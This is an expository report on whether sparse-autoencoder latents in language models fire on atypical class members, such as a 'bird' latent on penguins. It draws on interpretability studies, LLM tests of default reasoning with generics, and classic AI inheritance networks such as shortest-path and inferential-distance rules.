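# Is-a hierarchies with exceptions in sparse autoencoders of language models: what can fail and how to test for it

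## Sparse autoencoders, latents and is-a hierarchies

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts a person can label. These parts are called latents. Each latent stays at zero on most inputs and takes a positive value, or "fires", on a few. If a latent fires on sentences about sparrows and robins and on little else, a researcher will probably label it "bird" and may then use it to detect birds. Researchers treat latents labelled "harmful request" in much the same way, though mistakes there matter more. How reliable the label is depends on whether the latent also fires on less typical members of the class. The standard example is the penguin, which is a bird but does not fly.

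### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it turns every token into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, the activation vector. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the view on which most SAE work rests. A concept that the model uses, which they call a feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. A token that involves several concepts gets the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of the concept. With invented strengths, and with d(…) for a direction, the vector for "penguin" might be

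x = 3·d(bird) + 2·d(cold places) + 1·d(starts with P) + …

We can test whether the model treats a token as a bird by measuring how far the token's vector extends along d(bird). In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) derived how such directions should be arranged when one concept contains another. They tested the result on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a lexical database that files owls under birds and birds under animals. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found a similar arrangement in word2vec, a much simpler system that learns only which words occur near one another. On their account, the geometry is a by-product of word statistics and holds only approximately, so d(bird) should be a good but imperfect measure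 of whether the model treats a token as a bird.

Language models represent many more concepts than their vectors have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed how this can work by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, because a feature that is present makes features with overlapping directions look faintly present too. This interference stays low when features are rare, because they seldom occur together.

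Larger spaces have room for many more directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations for testing SAEs and fitted 16,384 directions into 768 dimensions. The cosine similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour averaged only about 0.15, where 0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction. Packing directions this way makes the vector harder to interpret, because no single coordinate has to correspond to "bird".

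### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to undo the sum. It takes an activation vector x, works out a list z of latent activations, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

z = σ(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

Each row of the encoder matrix E is one latent's encoder direction, and the SAE scores the input against each row. The nonlinearity σ sets low scores to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one latent's decoder direction, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to the latent's activation. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. In the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, S(z) penalizes latent activity, and λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the error. Some designs add a term to discourage latents from becoming permanently inactive.

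The main designs differ in how they keep z sparse:

- An L1 SAE uses the ReLU function for σ, which turns negative scores into zero, and charges for the sum of all latent activations.
- A TopK SAE drops the charge and keeps only the k highest scores on each input. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, used this design to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.
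- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets any score below it to zero.

Whatever the design, L0 is the average number of latents active per input, and a lower L0 means a sparser code.

The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents and includes no term for concepts such as "bird". A person or a second language model labels each latent afterwards by looking at where it fires. This report therefore distinguishes features from latents, although much of the literature uses the terms interchangeably. A *feature* belongs to the language model and exists whether or not anyone trains an SAE. A *latent* belongs to the SAE and is at best a good approximation to a feature. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls a latent a candidate unit of analysis. A latent's decoder direction may match d(bird) almost perfectly while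 its encoder fails to activate it for some birds.

Some of these failures have nothing to do with the kind of bird. A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest-scoring latents, so a latent can turn off because others score slightly higher, even though the evidence for its own concept has hardly changed. Huang and colleagues measured how often a latent that fires on a text still fires on a paraphrase of it. In the narrowest of their GPT-2 SAEs, rare latents (those active on roughly 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs) still fired 65 per cent of the time. In the widest, which also had the largest k, the figure was 58.5 per cent. Common latents still fired more than 95 per cent of the time in all the SAEs. A "bird" latent that stays off for one sentence about a penguin is therefore weak evidence of a problem, and the pattern to worry about is a latent that stays off for penguins in general.

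### Is-a as implication

"A penguin is a bird" is an is-a statement. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, define a hierarchy of features by an implication between firings: a child feature and a parent feature form a hierarchy if the parent is present every time the child is. For the running example,

sparrow ⇒ bird, robin ⇒ bird, penguin ⇒ bird.

The arrows run in one direction only, since many birds are not penguins. We can also read them as set inclusion, where the inputs that involve penguins are a subset of the inputs that involve birds. Such a hierarchy is strict, meaning that a single penguin that is not a bird would break it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso impose this rule on their artificial data, where "golden retriever" sits under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". They set the strength of the child to zero whenever the parent is absent.

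The implication bird ⇒ flies does not hold strictly, because sparrows and robins fly but penguins, which are also birds, do not. The example therefore contains three strict links from subclass to class (sparrow, robin and penguin to bird) and one loose link from the class to a typical property (bird to flies).

The strict links hold between features, and whether they also hold between latents is a matter for measurement. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, make it a requirement, which they call activation implication, and score it as

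P(parent latent active | child latent active).

A score of 1 for the pair "bird" and "penguin" would mean that the "bird" latent fires on every input where the "penguin" latent does. Their hierarchies are somewhat looser than is-a, since they also place "tennis racket" under "tennis". In experiments on SAEs trained on images, they found that feature absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies. In feature absorption, a specific latent incorporates the general concept's direction and the general latent stays off. The "bird" latent can therefore fail to fire on some inputs where the "penguin" latent fires, even though every penguin is a bird.

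### Scoring a latent as a detector

Calling a latent "bird" amounts to proposing it as a classifier, and the usual measures for classifiers apply:

- precision = inputs with a bird on which the latent fires ÷ all inputs on which the latent fires
- recall = inputs with a bird on which the latent fires ÷ all inputs with a bird
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 mentions of birds: 500 of sparrows, 460 of robins and 40 of penguins. The "bird" latent fires on every sparrow and every robin, on no penguin, and on 40 things that are not birds. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.96. These scores are high even though recall on penguins is zero, because penguins are only 4 per cent of the birds. An evaluation of a general latent therefore has to report recall for each subclass.

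Real latents often do worse overall. Chanin and colleagues tested how well latents identify the first letter of a word, a task with unambiguous answers. They used latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with high L0. One latent appeared to detect words that start with S and reached an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", although the model could spell that word correctly.

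Checking that last clause requires evidence about the model that does not come from the SAE, and the standard way to get it is a linear probe. This is a linear classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained on labelled activation vectors, here "bird" and "not bird". It learns one weight per dimension, so its weights form a direction, which serves as an estimate of the feature. If the probe classifies penguins as birds but the latent does not activate on them, the information was in the activation vector and the latent missed it. In the first-letter task, no Gemma Scope SAE matched the probe. A probe needs labels, however, and its success shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Chanin and colleagues therefore also removed individual latents and tested whether the model could still spell.

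A k-sparse probe measures how much of a concept a handful of latents capture. It is a linear classifier trained on only the k latents most relevant to the concept. Chanin and colleagues choose these by training a probe on all the latents with a penalty on large weights, then keeping the k latents with the largest weights. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, chooses them by comparing each latent's average activation on examples with and without the concept. With k = 1, the probe gives the score of the best single latent. Raising k shows whether further latents hold part of the concept.

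In feature splitting, which is common and harmless, a concept that has one latent in a small SAE has several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for words beginning with an uppercase "L". They count a split when going from k to k + 1 latents raises F1 by more than 0.03, and in the clear cases F1 rose by between 0.05 and 0.1. A "bird" latent might likewise split into "songbird" and "seabird". Each would have a recognisable meaning, and together they would still cover sparrows, robins and penguins. An auditor would have to find both latents, but neither label would overstate what its latent covers. The harmful case is a latent that still seems to represent birds in general but does not fire on penguins.

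### Why labels do not reveal the gap

Labels usually come from the inputs on which a latent fires, often those on which it fires most strongly. Karvonen and colleagues describe the common automated method. A language model reads a range of activating examples and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict which texts in a mixture of new activating texts and random controls activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

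This procedure tests precision, because it starts from texts on which the latent fires and checks whether the concept is present. A test of recall would start from texts that contain the concept and check whether the latent fires. A text about penguins on which the "bird" latent stays off can enter the procedure only as a random control, and few random texts are about penguins. If one did appear, the language model would wrongly predict that the latent fires, but this single error would look like noise.

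Gao and colleagues cite a case from earlier work in which this went wrong. A unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" but did not fire on most other uses of "stop", yet the explanation "stop" received a high score. They describe the explanation as having good recall and poor precision. If we instead treat the unit as a detector of "stop", the terms swap, and the unit has good precision and poor recall.

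Some well-labelled latents have poor coverage. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, asked it for ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with excellent interpretability scores, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation does not explain the misses, since human judges rated 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent for genuine activating texts.

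So about 6 per cent of the latents with the best labels have serious gaps even on texts similar to those on which they already fire. The test is probably too lenient to catch a "bird" latent that misses penguins. The language model writes the new texts by imitating texts on which the latent fires, so if the latent never fires on penguins, the model has no penguin examples to imitate. The latent could then get a perfect score on sparrows and robins alone.

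To find the gap, we need texts chosen because they are about penguins. Even then, the result needs interpreting, because penguins are atypical birds and a language model might represent them that way. If the "bird" latent doesn't activate on penguins, the exception could come from the animals, the language model or the SAE.

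## Exceptions in the world, in the model and in the code

Before testing a "bird" latent on penguins, we have to decide what result would be correct. The SAE has made an error only if the model represents a penguin as a bird and the latent stays off.

### Three kinds of exception

A *property exception* is a subclass that belongs to the class but lacks a property typical of it, as penguins lack flight. A *membership exception* is a case that the model treats as a weak member of the class or as a non-member. Bats are a plausible example, since they fly but are not birds. Eleanor Rosch nevertheless included the bat as an atypical bird in a 1973 study of categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) digitised the data from that study and two other older data sets to compare people with language models. A *missed subclass* is one that the model represents as belonging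 to the class but on which the general latent does not fire.

The table gives the firing pattern to expect in each case, assuming that the SAE has a latent for each of the concepts.

| Input | What the model represents | "bird" latent | "flies" latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow (ordinary member) | a bird that flies | on | on | "sparrow" on |
| penguin (property exception) | a bird that does not fly | on | off | "penguin" on |
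| bat (membership exception) | a flying animal, at most marginally a bird | off or weak | on | "bat" on |
| penguin (missed subclass) | a bird that does not fly | off, should be on | off | "penguin" on |

On penguins, the "flies" latent should be inactive but the "bird" latent should stay active, because a penguin is a bird even though it can't fly. An auditor who sees both latents inactive could mistake this for correct handling of an exception.

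The "bird" latent can be off in both of the last two rows. Only the second column separates them, and a tester needs a linear probe or similar evidence to fill it in.

### One link with several meanings

The table takes "a penguin is a bird" to mean that every penguin belongs to the set of birds. People who built explicit networks of concepts for AI programs found that an is-a link could mean several other things. Ronald Brachman's 1983 article *What is-a is and isn't* catalogued the common interpretations and argued that designers should break the link into its component meanings and build with those instead. Weida (1991), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Definitional Taxonomies*, went through Brachman's catalogue with examples about elephants. Between two general concepts, the link can mean:

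- that one set contains another, as the set of elephants contains the Asian elephants
- that a conditional holds without exception: for every x, if x is an Asian elephant, then x is an elephant
- that one concept is a kind of the other, a narrower relation than the conditional because not every predicate picks out a kind
- that one description includes another, as being a triangle includes being a polygon

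A link from an individual to a general concept can also be read in other ways. In one, the general concept stands for a typical member, as in "Poachers value the elephant for its ivory tusks". The sentence does not refer to a particular elephant, and a tuskless elephant would not make it false.

Weida thought the four general readings differed mostly in nuance, which is fair when the hierarchy is strict, because every Asian elephant is an elephant under all four. The readings differ more once exceptions are allowed. If designers let the conditional have exceptions, it becomes a default, a rule that holds unless something more specific overrides it. The typical-member reading needs no such change, because it does not commit anyone to a claim about all members.

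Designers still differ on what an is-a relation means. *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs* (2024) defines a concept as the set of its instances, so every paediatric surgeon must be a surgeon. In the Scone knowledge base, which *Score* (2023) extends with a rule engine, the node for "elephant" stands for a typical elephant. *Topological properties and organizing principles of semantic networks* (2023) lists an is-a relation that covers both subtypes and single instances, because ordinary language often does not distinguish the two.

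The label "bird" on a latent has the same ambiguity. If it names a set, the latent should fire on penguins as well as robins. If it names a typical bird, the latent measures resemblance to that bird, and we should expect it to fire more weakly on penguins. If it names a bundle of defaults (flies, sings, builds nests), a penguin matches only part of the bundle, and it is unclear how strongly the latent should fire. SAE training doesn't select one of these readings, so the auditor has to choose one based on how the latent will be used. For example, a filter built on a "harmful request" latent needs the set reading, because it must also catch unusual harmful requests.

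### Counter-example, error or exception

Suppose we adopt the set reading and the latent stays off for penguins. Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz (2024), in *Know your exceptions*, offer a useful way to sort out what has happened. They start from a generalisation and a case that should fall under it but does not, and distinguish three possibilities:

- In a *counter-example*, the generalisation is false. "The school can be reached only by bus or train" is simply wrong if Bob arrives by car.
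- In an *error*, the record of the case is wrong. Students have unique card numbers, but someone registered Alice with a number that is not unique.
- In an *exception*, the generalisation and the case are both correct. Students have no salary, but Eve is a PhD student with a bursary.

The generalisation "this latent fires on birds" can fail on a penguin text for different reasons. If the latent has learned something narrower, such as "garden bird", the penguin is a counter-example and the latent needs a new label. If the latent covers birds broadly but omits penguins, even though the model represents them as birds, the SAE has made a missed-subclass error. If the model itself does not represent the penguin as a bird, the latent's silence is a legitimate exception. We cannot tell a narrow latent from a broad one that omits penguins using a single penguin text, because both would be silent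 on it, so we need results on many subclasses, including other flightless birds and other seabirds.

Sacco and colleagues also give four reasons why knowledge has exceptions. It can be incomplete, uncertain, vague or deliberately simplified. "Birds fly" looks like a simplification, since a zoologist could replace it with a longer and more accurate rule. Membership exceptions come mostly from vagueness, where the border of the concept is unclear. Unlike the question of whether a given species flies, the question of whether a cushion is furniture can't be settled by learning more facts.

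Exceptions are also relative to a generalisation. Penguins are exceptions to "birds fly", while cuckoos, which do fly, are exceptions to "birds build nests". Both are birds, so it is an error if the "bird" latent does not activate on them. A tester therefore needs a separate list of exceptions for each property latent, and the list for the "bird" latent should contain only cases where it is unclear whether something is a bird.

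Lists of exceptions will never be complete. Sacco and colleagues describe a dilemma familiar from the philosophy of science. If we try to make "carnivores eat meat" a strict law by naming every exception, we will almost certainly forget one and the law will be false, whereas "carnivores eat meat except those that do not" is true but nearly empty. Their exception is Po the panda, who belongs to the order Carnivora but lives on plants. A test of a "flies" latent is therefore best limited to subclasses for which the tester has checked whether the members fly.

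### Why "birds fly" survives the penguin

"Birds fly" contains no "all" or "most". Linguists call such sentences generics. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, follow a standard analysis that gives the sentence a special operator, Gen:

Gen[x](bird(x); flies(x))

This means roughly "if x is a bird, then, typically, x flies". A single penguin makes the universal statement ∀x(bird(x) → flies(x)), "all birds fly", false, but the generic stays true because penguins are not typical birds in this respect.

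However, "typically" does not mean "in most cases". Most Canadians are right-handed, yet "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true, though only female ducks do. People also accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", although few mosquitoes do. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2024) gives a similar example about ticks and Lyme disease. Generics that people accept despite so few true cases tend to concern striking or dangerous properties. Linguists have not found a rule that predicts which exceptions a generic allows.

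This makes property latents harder to test than class latents, because we can't infer how often the latent should fire from the share of members that have the property. Text about mosquitoes often mentions malaria, so a model's vector for "mosquito" may well have a large component in the malaria direction. A "malaria" latent that fired on most mentions of mosquitoes would then be faithful to the model, even though most mosquitoes don't carry malaria.

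Penguins raise the opposite difficulty because text about them often says that they cannot fly, so the vector may contain the topic of flight but not the ability. The "off" in the table's "flies" column therefore applies to a latent for the ability to fly, not to one for the topic of flight, which should fire on "penguins cannot fly". Texts that mention penguins without mentioning flight give a cleaner test, though the association between the two might still be strong enough to activate a topic latent.

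### How language models reason with exceptions

It would be odd to expect a clean pattern of latents if language models could not handle exceptions at all. Two studies use models' answers to test whether they can. Leidinger and colleagues tested seven open-weight models that were current in early 2024, including Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B. They used about 650 everyday generics with about 19,000 examples and exceptions, and 260 abstract pairs such as "Birds have property P" and "Eagles do not have property P". They kept the everyday generics that a model accepted when asked about them alone, then asked again after adding a statement such as "Penguins don't fly". They asked the question in three wordings and took the majority answer.

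When an exception came first, agreement with the generic fell significantly for every model on both data sets. On the abstract pairs, it fell to zero for four of the seven models. Leidinger and colleagues describe this as in line with human reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that people still accept "birds fly" after hearing about penguins, whereas a classical reasoner would reject it, since a model that stops agreeing with the generic after one exception behaves more like the classical reasoner.

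The study's control conditions cast doubt on both readings. Agreement also fell after a supporting example such as "Owls fly", to below 10 per cent for Mixtral on the abstract pairs. After an unrelated statement, it fell below 50 per cent for four models on the everyday generics. Some of the drop may come from being asked the same question twice, which in conversation often suggests that the first answer was wrong. In the abstract pairs, property P is also unspecified, so one exception is a large part of the available evidence, and giving up the generic is not obviously a mistake. The study is good evidence that these models' answers were unstable, but weak evidence about how the models understood generics.

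Kirkpatrick and Sterken ran a larger and more controlled test on 28 models from 2023 and 2024. They took 20 patterns of inference from the literature on default reasoning and wrote 20 instances of each. In one pattern, the Penguin Principle, the premises are that birds fly, penguins don't fly, all penguins are birds, and Tweety is a penguin and a bird. The right conclusion is that Tweety doesn't fly, because the rule about the narrower class overrides the rule about the broader one. In the Independence pattern, dogs are hairy and have four legs, but the dog Fido has three. Fido should still count as hairy, because an exception to one generalisation doesn't affect the others. In the Nixon Diamond, Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, and the defaults for the two groups conflict over whether he is a pacifist. Neither group is part of the other, so the right response is to draw no conclusion.

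On 15 uncontroversial inferences, where guessing would score 50 per cent, the best models did very well:

| Model | Accuracy, direct answer (%) | Change with step-by-step reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5 | −7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5 | −12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 92.7 | −11.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B Instruct | 86.4 | −18.4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2 | +17.4 |
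| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 78.1 | −41.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 52.7 | −1.0 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points among models that had scored above 75 per cent. In the wrong answers that Kirkpatrick and Sterken read, models often treated an exception as refuting the generic, or applied a standard of strict deduction to questions that required only a reasonable inference.

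A second experiment tested for that confusion directly. Given that Chuck is a cat, the generic "cats are cute" makes it reasonable to infer that Chuck is cute, but only "all cats are cute" makes the inference deductively valid. For this simplest pattern, the models accepted the inference from the generic as reasonable 80.5 per cent of the time. They rejected it as a deduction only 25.1 per cent of the time, so they accepted it in about 75 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent when the premise included "all". Adding "all" made almost no difference to the average answer, so these models may have been treating generics as universal statements, or they may just have been inclined to say yes.

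Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores don't show the limit of what current systems can do. They are still useful here because much SAE research uses models of the same generation. Gemma 2 9B, whose instruction-tuned version was one of the better performers, belongs to the family that the Gemma Scope SAEs cover. A model that gets nine in ten of these inferences right can distinguish "is a bird" from "flies" when given explicit premises.

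That does not show how the model represents an actual penguin. Kirkpatrick and Sterken also ran the test with invented words such as "zarpies", and the pattern of answers barely changed (a correlation of 0.95 with the real-word version). The models were responding to the form of the argument, which they can do without any stored knowledge of birds. An SAE's input is the activation vector for "penguin" in ordinary text, where nobody has supplied the premises.

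### Typicality and graded membership

People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and psychologists have measured such differences in typicality since the 1970s. If language models also represent category membership as a matter of degree, a "bird" latent that responds weakly to penguins might accurately reflect how the model represents them.

Shani and colleagues compared more than 40 models, from 300 million to 72 billion parameters, with human ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from studies published in 1973, 1975 and 1978. They first clustered the models' vectors for the items and measured how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The vectors that models assign to words before any processing scored about 0.45 on average, and those from each model's best-matching layer scored about 0.55. The models'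 categories therefore broadly resemble human ones.

For typicality, however, most models' rank correlation with human ratings was below 0.2, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. But that figure comes from the unprocessed word vectors, and SAEs usually take their input from later layers, where context has already changed the vectors.

Other studies find more sensitivity to typicality. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) cites work from 2021 and 2024 that found typicality effects in language models, and stronger ones in models that combine text and images. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian categories, compared how well models predicted two sentences of the form "X is a type of Y", one with an example that people think of readily and one with an example that they don't. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was almost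 20 per cent more accurate when the gap between the two examples was large than when it was small. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations derived from Llama 3 70B followed human category structure more clearly than static word vectors did. Models of this generation probably distinguish a typical bird, such as a robin, from an atypical one, such as a penguin, without reproducing the finer human ordering of typicality.

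Human ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring the model. Even if people rate penguins and ostriches as equally poor examples of birds, a model might place one close to robins and the other far away. The fact that people find penguins atypical is not enough reason to excuse a "bird" latent that misses them.

An atypical member of a category can still clearly belong to it. Penguins, for example, are poor examples of birds but are certainly birds. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) collected separate ratings of typicality and membership. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robin's vector extends 3 units along d(bird), a penguin's 1.5, a bat's 0.3 and a teapot's 0. The penguin's value is half the robin's but still well above the bat's and the teapot's. A faithful "bird" latent would fire about half as strongly for the penguin as for the robin.

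Suppose the SAE uses JumpReLU with a threshold of 2 for this latent. The latent fires on robins and outputs exactly zero for penguins, bats and teapots. The zero is faithful for teapots and close enough for bats. For penguins it is a missed subclass, because the model separates penguins from non-birds and the latent does not. With a threshold of 1, the latent would have fired on penguins too. Graded membership in the model can thus lead to an all-or-nothing gap in the code, so a tester should record how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires.

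### Hard cases

Some test items do not fit neatly into the table, and it is better to decide how to score them before seeing the results.

Botanists classify tomatoes as fruit, but cooks treat them as vegetables. A "fruit" latent that fires on a text about how tomato plants reproduce but not on a pasta recipe may reflect how the model uses context. Squash has the same problem, and it appears as a less typical fruit in the 1975 ratings that Shani and colleagues used. Neither word belongs in a pass-or-fail test of recall. A tester can report their results separately, by context, and check whether the latent's activation changes when the model's treatment of the word changes.

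A toy bird is not a bird. Adding a word usually narrows a class (a white bird is a bird), but words such as "toy", "fake" and "plastic" can take the thing out of the class, and a test set built by searching for "bird" will include these cases. GPT-type models read from left to right, so the vector for "bird" can reflect "toy" in "the toy bird" but cannot reflect "plastic" in "the bird was made of plastic". A latent that fires on "bird" in the second example is not an error, given what the model had read by then. The test should check a later token, such as a pronoun that refers back to the toy.

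A duck decoy is built to look like a duck, and hunters use it around real ducks. If the "bird" latent fires on "decoy", the cause could be the decoy's shape, real ducks mentioned nearby, or the model's failure to distinguish decoys from real ducks. Decoys therefore test the latent's precision but provide little evidence about whether it covers all real birds. They are most informative in pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the duck is real.

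**Figurative uses** are the easiest to overlook. The Pittsburgh Penguins are an ice hockey team, and an "early bird" is usually a person. A "bird" latent that stays off for "the Penguins won in overtime" is probably right. If a tester collects penguin texts by keyword and a fifth of them are about hockey, a perfect latent would have a measured recall of only 80 per cent. If a latent does fire on a figurative use, the result is ambiguous, because the model may still represent some of the literal meaning, especially where the writer plays on it.

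The same distinctions apply to a latent labelled "harmful request". "How do I kill a zombie process?" uses "kill" figuratively, so the latent should not fire. A request for a crime scene in a novel is more like the tomato example, because whether it counts as harmful depends on whose policy applies and how much detail the writer wants. A friendly message asking for help to find an ex-partner who has moved away to escape the sender is a harmful request, even though it lacks the violent words typical of one. If the model represents it as harmful, the general latent should fire.

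## How inheritance networks and default logics handle exceptions

A text about penguins activates a faithful "bird" latent but not a faithful "flies" latent. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, AI researchers tried to build the same distinction into programs that stored facts about classes explicitly, so that penguins would inherit most properties of birds but not flight. Several methods worked on the simplest examples and failed on slightly larger ones. The failures are easy to reproduce by hand, starting with a network of four links.

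### Shortest-path inheritance

Schlechta (2007), in *An Analysis of Defeasible Inheritance Systems*, defines an inheritance network as a finite directed graph without cycles that has two kinds of link. A positive link X → Y means that normal members of X are in Y. A negative link X ↛ Y means that normal members of X are not in Y. The node at the start of a link can also be an individual. The standard example is:

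- Tweety → penguin
- penguin → bird
- bird → flies
- penguin ↛ flies

A program answers questions about Tweety by following links from the Tweety node. A path of positive links supports the conclusion that Tweety has the property at its end, and a path whose last link is negative supports the opposite conclusion. No path continues past a negative link, because knowing that Tweety is not among the things that fly does not tell us what else Tweety is. Two paths lead from Tweety to "flies":

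- Tweety → penguin → bird → flies (three links, so Tweety flies)
- Tweety → penguin ↛ flies (two links, so Tweety does not fly)

In NETL, a parallel computer design that Scott Fahlman published in 1979, each node has its own processor, and the processors pass markers along the links. Etherington (1983) explains in *Formalizing Non-Monotonic Reasoning Systems* that when two paths conflict, NETL accepts the conclusion of the shorter one. Path length is a rough measure of how specific the information is, since the classes closest to an individual are usually the narrowest. In this network the method gives the right answer, because the path through "penguin" alone has two links and the path through "bird" has three.

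Now suppose someone adds the link Tweety → bird, which is true but redundant because the network already implied it. The link creates a new two-link path, Tweety → bird → flies, which is as short as the path it conflicts with. Touretzky, Horty and Thomason (*A Clash of Intuitions*, 1987) note that in a tie, a shortest-path program either picks an answer arbitrarily or reports that both are true.

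The program gets the answer wrong if we add the fact that Tweety is an emperor penguin. The path to the right answer becomes Tweety → emperor penguin → penguin ↛ flies, which has three links. The path Tweety → bird → flies still has two, so the program concludes that Tweety flies. This error becomes more frequent as the designer classifies penguins more finely, because the correct path gets longer.

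Designers can't easily keep redundant facts out, because people naturally state them. Bastiaanse and Veltman (2016) explicitly placed the individual in both the narrow class and the broad one when they set out the general form of the penguin pattern. Kirkpatrick and Sterken also stated, in the premises they gave to language models, that Tweety is a penguin and a bird.

### Inferential distance

David Touretzky's thesis, *The Mathematics of Inheritance Systems*, identified redundant statements as one of two defects that had gone unnoticed in earlier systems because nobody had a formal theory of them. The other was the handling of networks that support more than one set of conclusions. Touretzky replaced path length with *inferential distance*, which asks whether one class lies on a path to the other. Etherington (1987), in *More On Inheritance Hierarchies with Exceptions*, gives a simplified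 version of the rule. Suppose an individual could inherit property P from class B and the absence of P from class C:

- If C is a kind of B, but B is not a kind of C, conclude that the individual lacks P.
- If B is a kind of C, but C is not a kind of B, conclude that the individual has P.
- Otherwise, draw no conclusion about P.

For Tweety, B is "bird", C is "penguin" and P is flight. A path leads from "penguin" to "bird" but none leads back, so Tweety does not fly. Adding the link Tweety → bird or the class "emperor penguin" does not change this result, because the rule does not count links. The path through the narrower class *preempts* the path through the broader one.

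The rule also handles exceptions to exceptions. Molluscs normally have shells. Cephalopods are molluscs but normally lack shells, and nautiluses are cephalopods that have them. Inferential distance lets us conclude that a nautilus has a shell and, by default, that a cephalopod not identified as a nautilus has none.

Preemption blocks only the conclusion that Tweety flies. Tweety is still a bird, and if we add bird → has wings, Tweety also has wings, because no path conflicts with Tweety → penguin → bird → has wings.

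All this depends on the graph having no cycles. Schlechta points out that adding bird → penguin would make preemption fail, because each class would then lie on a path to the other and neither would be more specific.

The repair also takes more computation, because whether one class is narrower than another can depend on links far away in the network. Etherington constructed two networks that look the same locally but require a program to process their nodes in different orders. Any scheme in which processors exchange information only within a fixed distance fails on similar networks. Touretzky's solution was to add redundant links beforehand so that marker passing gives correct answers. For example, a direct link Tweety ↛ flies would make the correct path the shortest again. The number of added links can grow with the square of the network's size, and this step has to be repeated after every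 change to the network.

### How far an exception reaches

Suppose the network also contains Tweety → Antarctic bird and Antarctic bird → bird, but has no link between "penguin" and "Antarctic bird", since some penguins live near the equator. This adds a third path to flight, Tweety → Antarctic bird → bird → flies, which does not go through "penguin".

Touretzky's original rule, *on-path preemption*, lets "penguin" override the direct link from Tweety to "bird" because that link skips "penguin", but "penguin" cannot override the path through "Antarctic bird" because it is not on that path. The conflict therefore remains, and whether Tweety flies is left undecided.

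Erik Sandewall argued that this was too strict and proposed the rule now known as *off-path preemption*. Under this rule Tweety does not fly, because "Antarctic bird" leads to "flies" only through "bird", and "penguin" already overrides what "bird" implies about flight. Sandewall's own example was Clyde, who is both a royal elephant and an African elephant. Elephants are grey but royal elephants are not, and most people conclude that Clyde is not grey.

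Touretzky and colleagues replied with a network of the same shape. Marines and chaplains are typically men, and men typically drink beer, but chaplains typically don't. George is a marine chaplain. Off-path preemption concludes that George does not drink beer, but this seems much less certain than the conclusion about Clyde. Marines may drink much more than other men, in which case it could be safer to assume that George drinks beer. A designer who knew this could add the link marine → drinks beer. The network already implies that marines typically drink beer, but the explicit link would count as extra evidence about George.

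The two networks differ only in their labels, so any rule that uses only the links must treat them the same way. Off-path preemption seems right for Tweety because we know that living in Antarctica does not help a bird to fly, but the network does not contain that knowledge.

### The Nixon diamond

In the Nixon diamond, one of the patterns that Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested, the path Nixon → Quaker → pacifist conflicts with the path Nixon → Republican ↛ pacifist. Neither Quaker nor Republican is narrower than the other. Shortest-path inheritance produces a tie here too, but this tie reflects a real ambiguity in the information.

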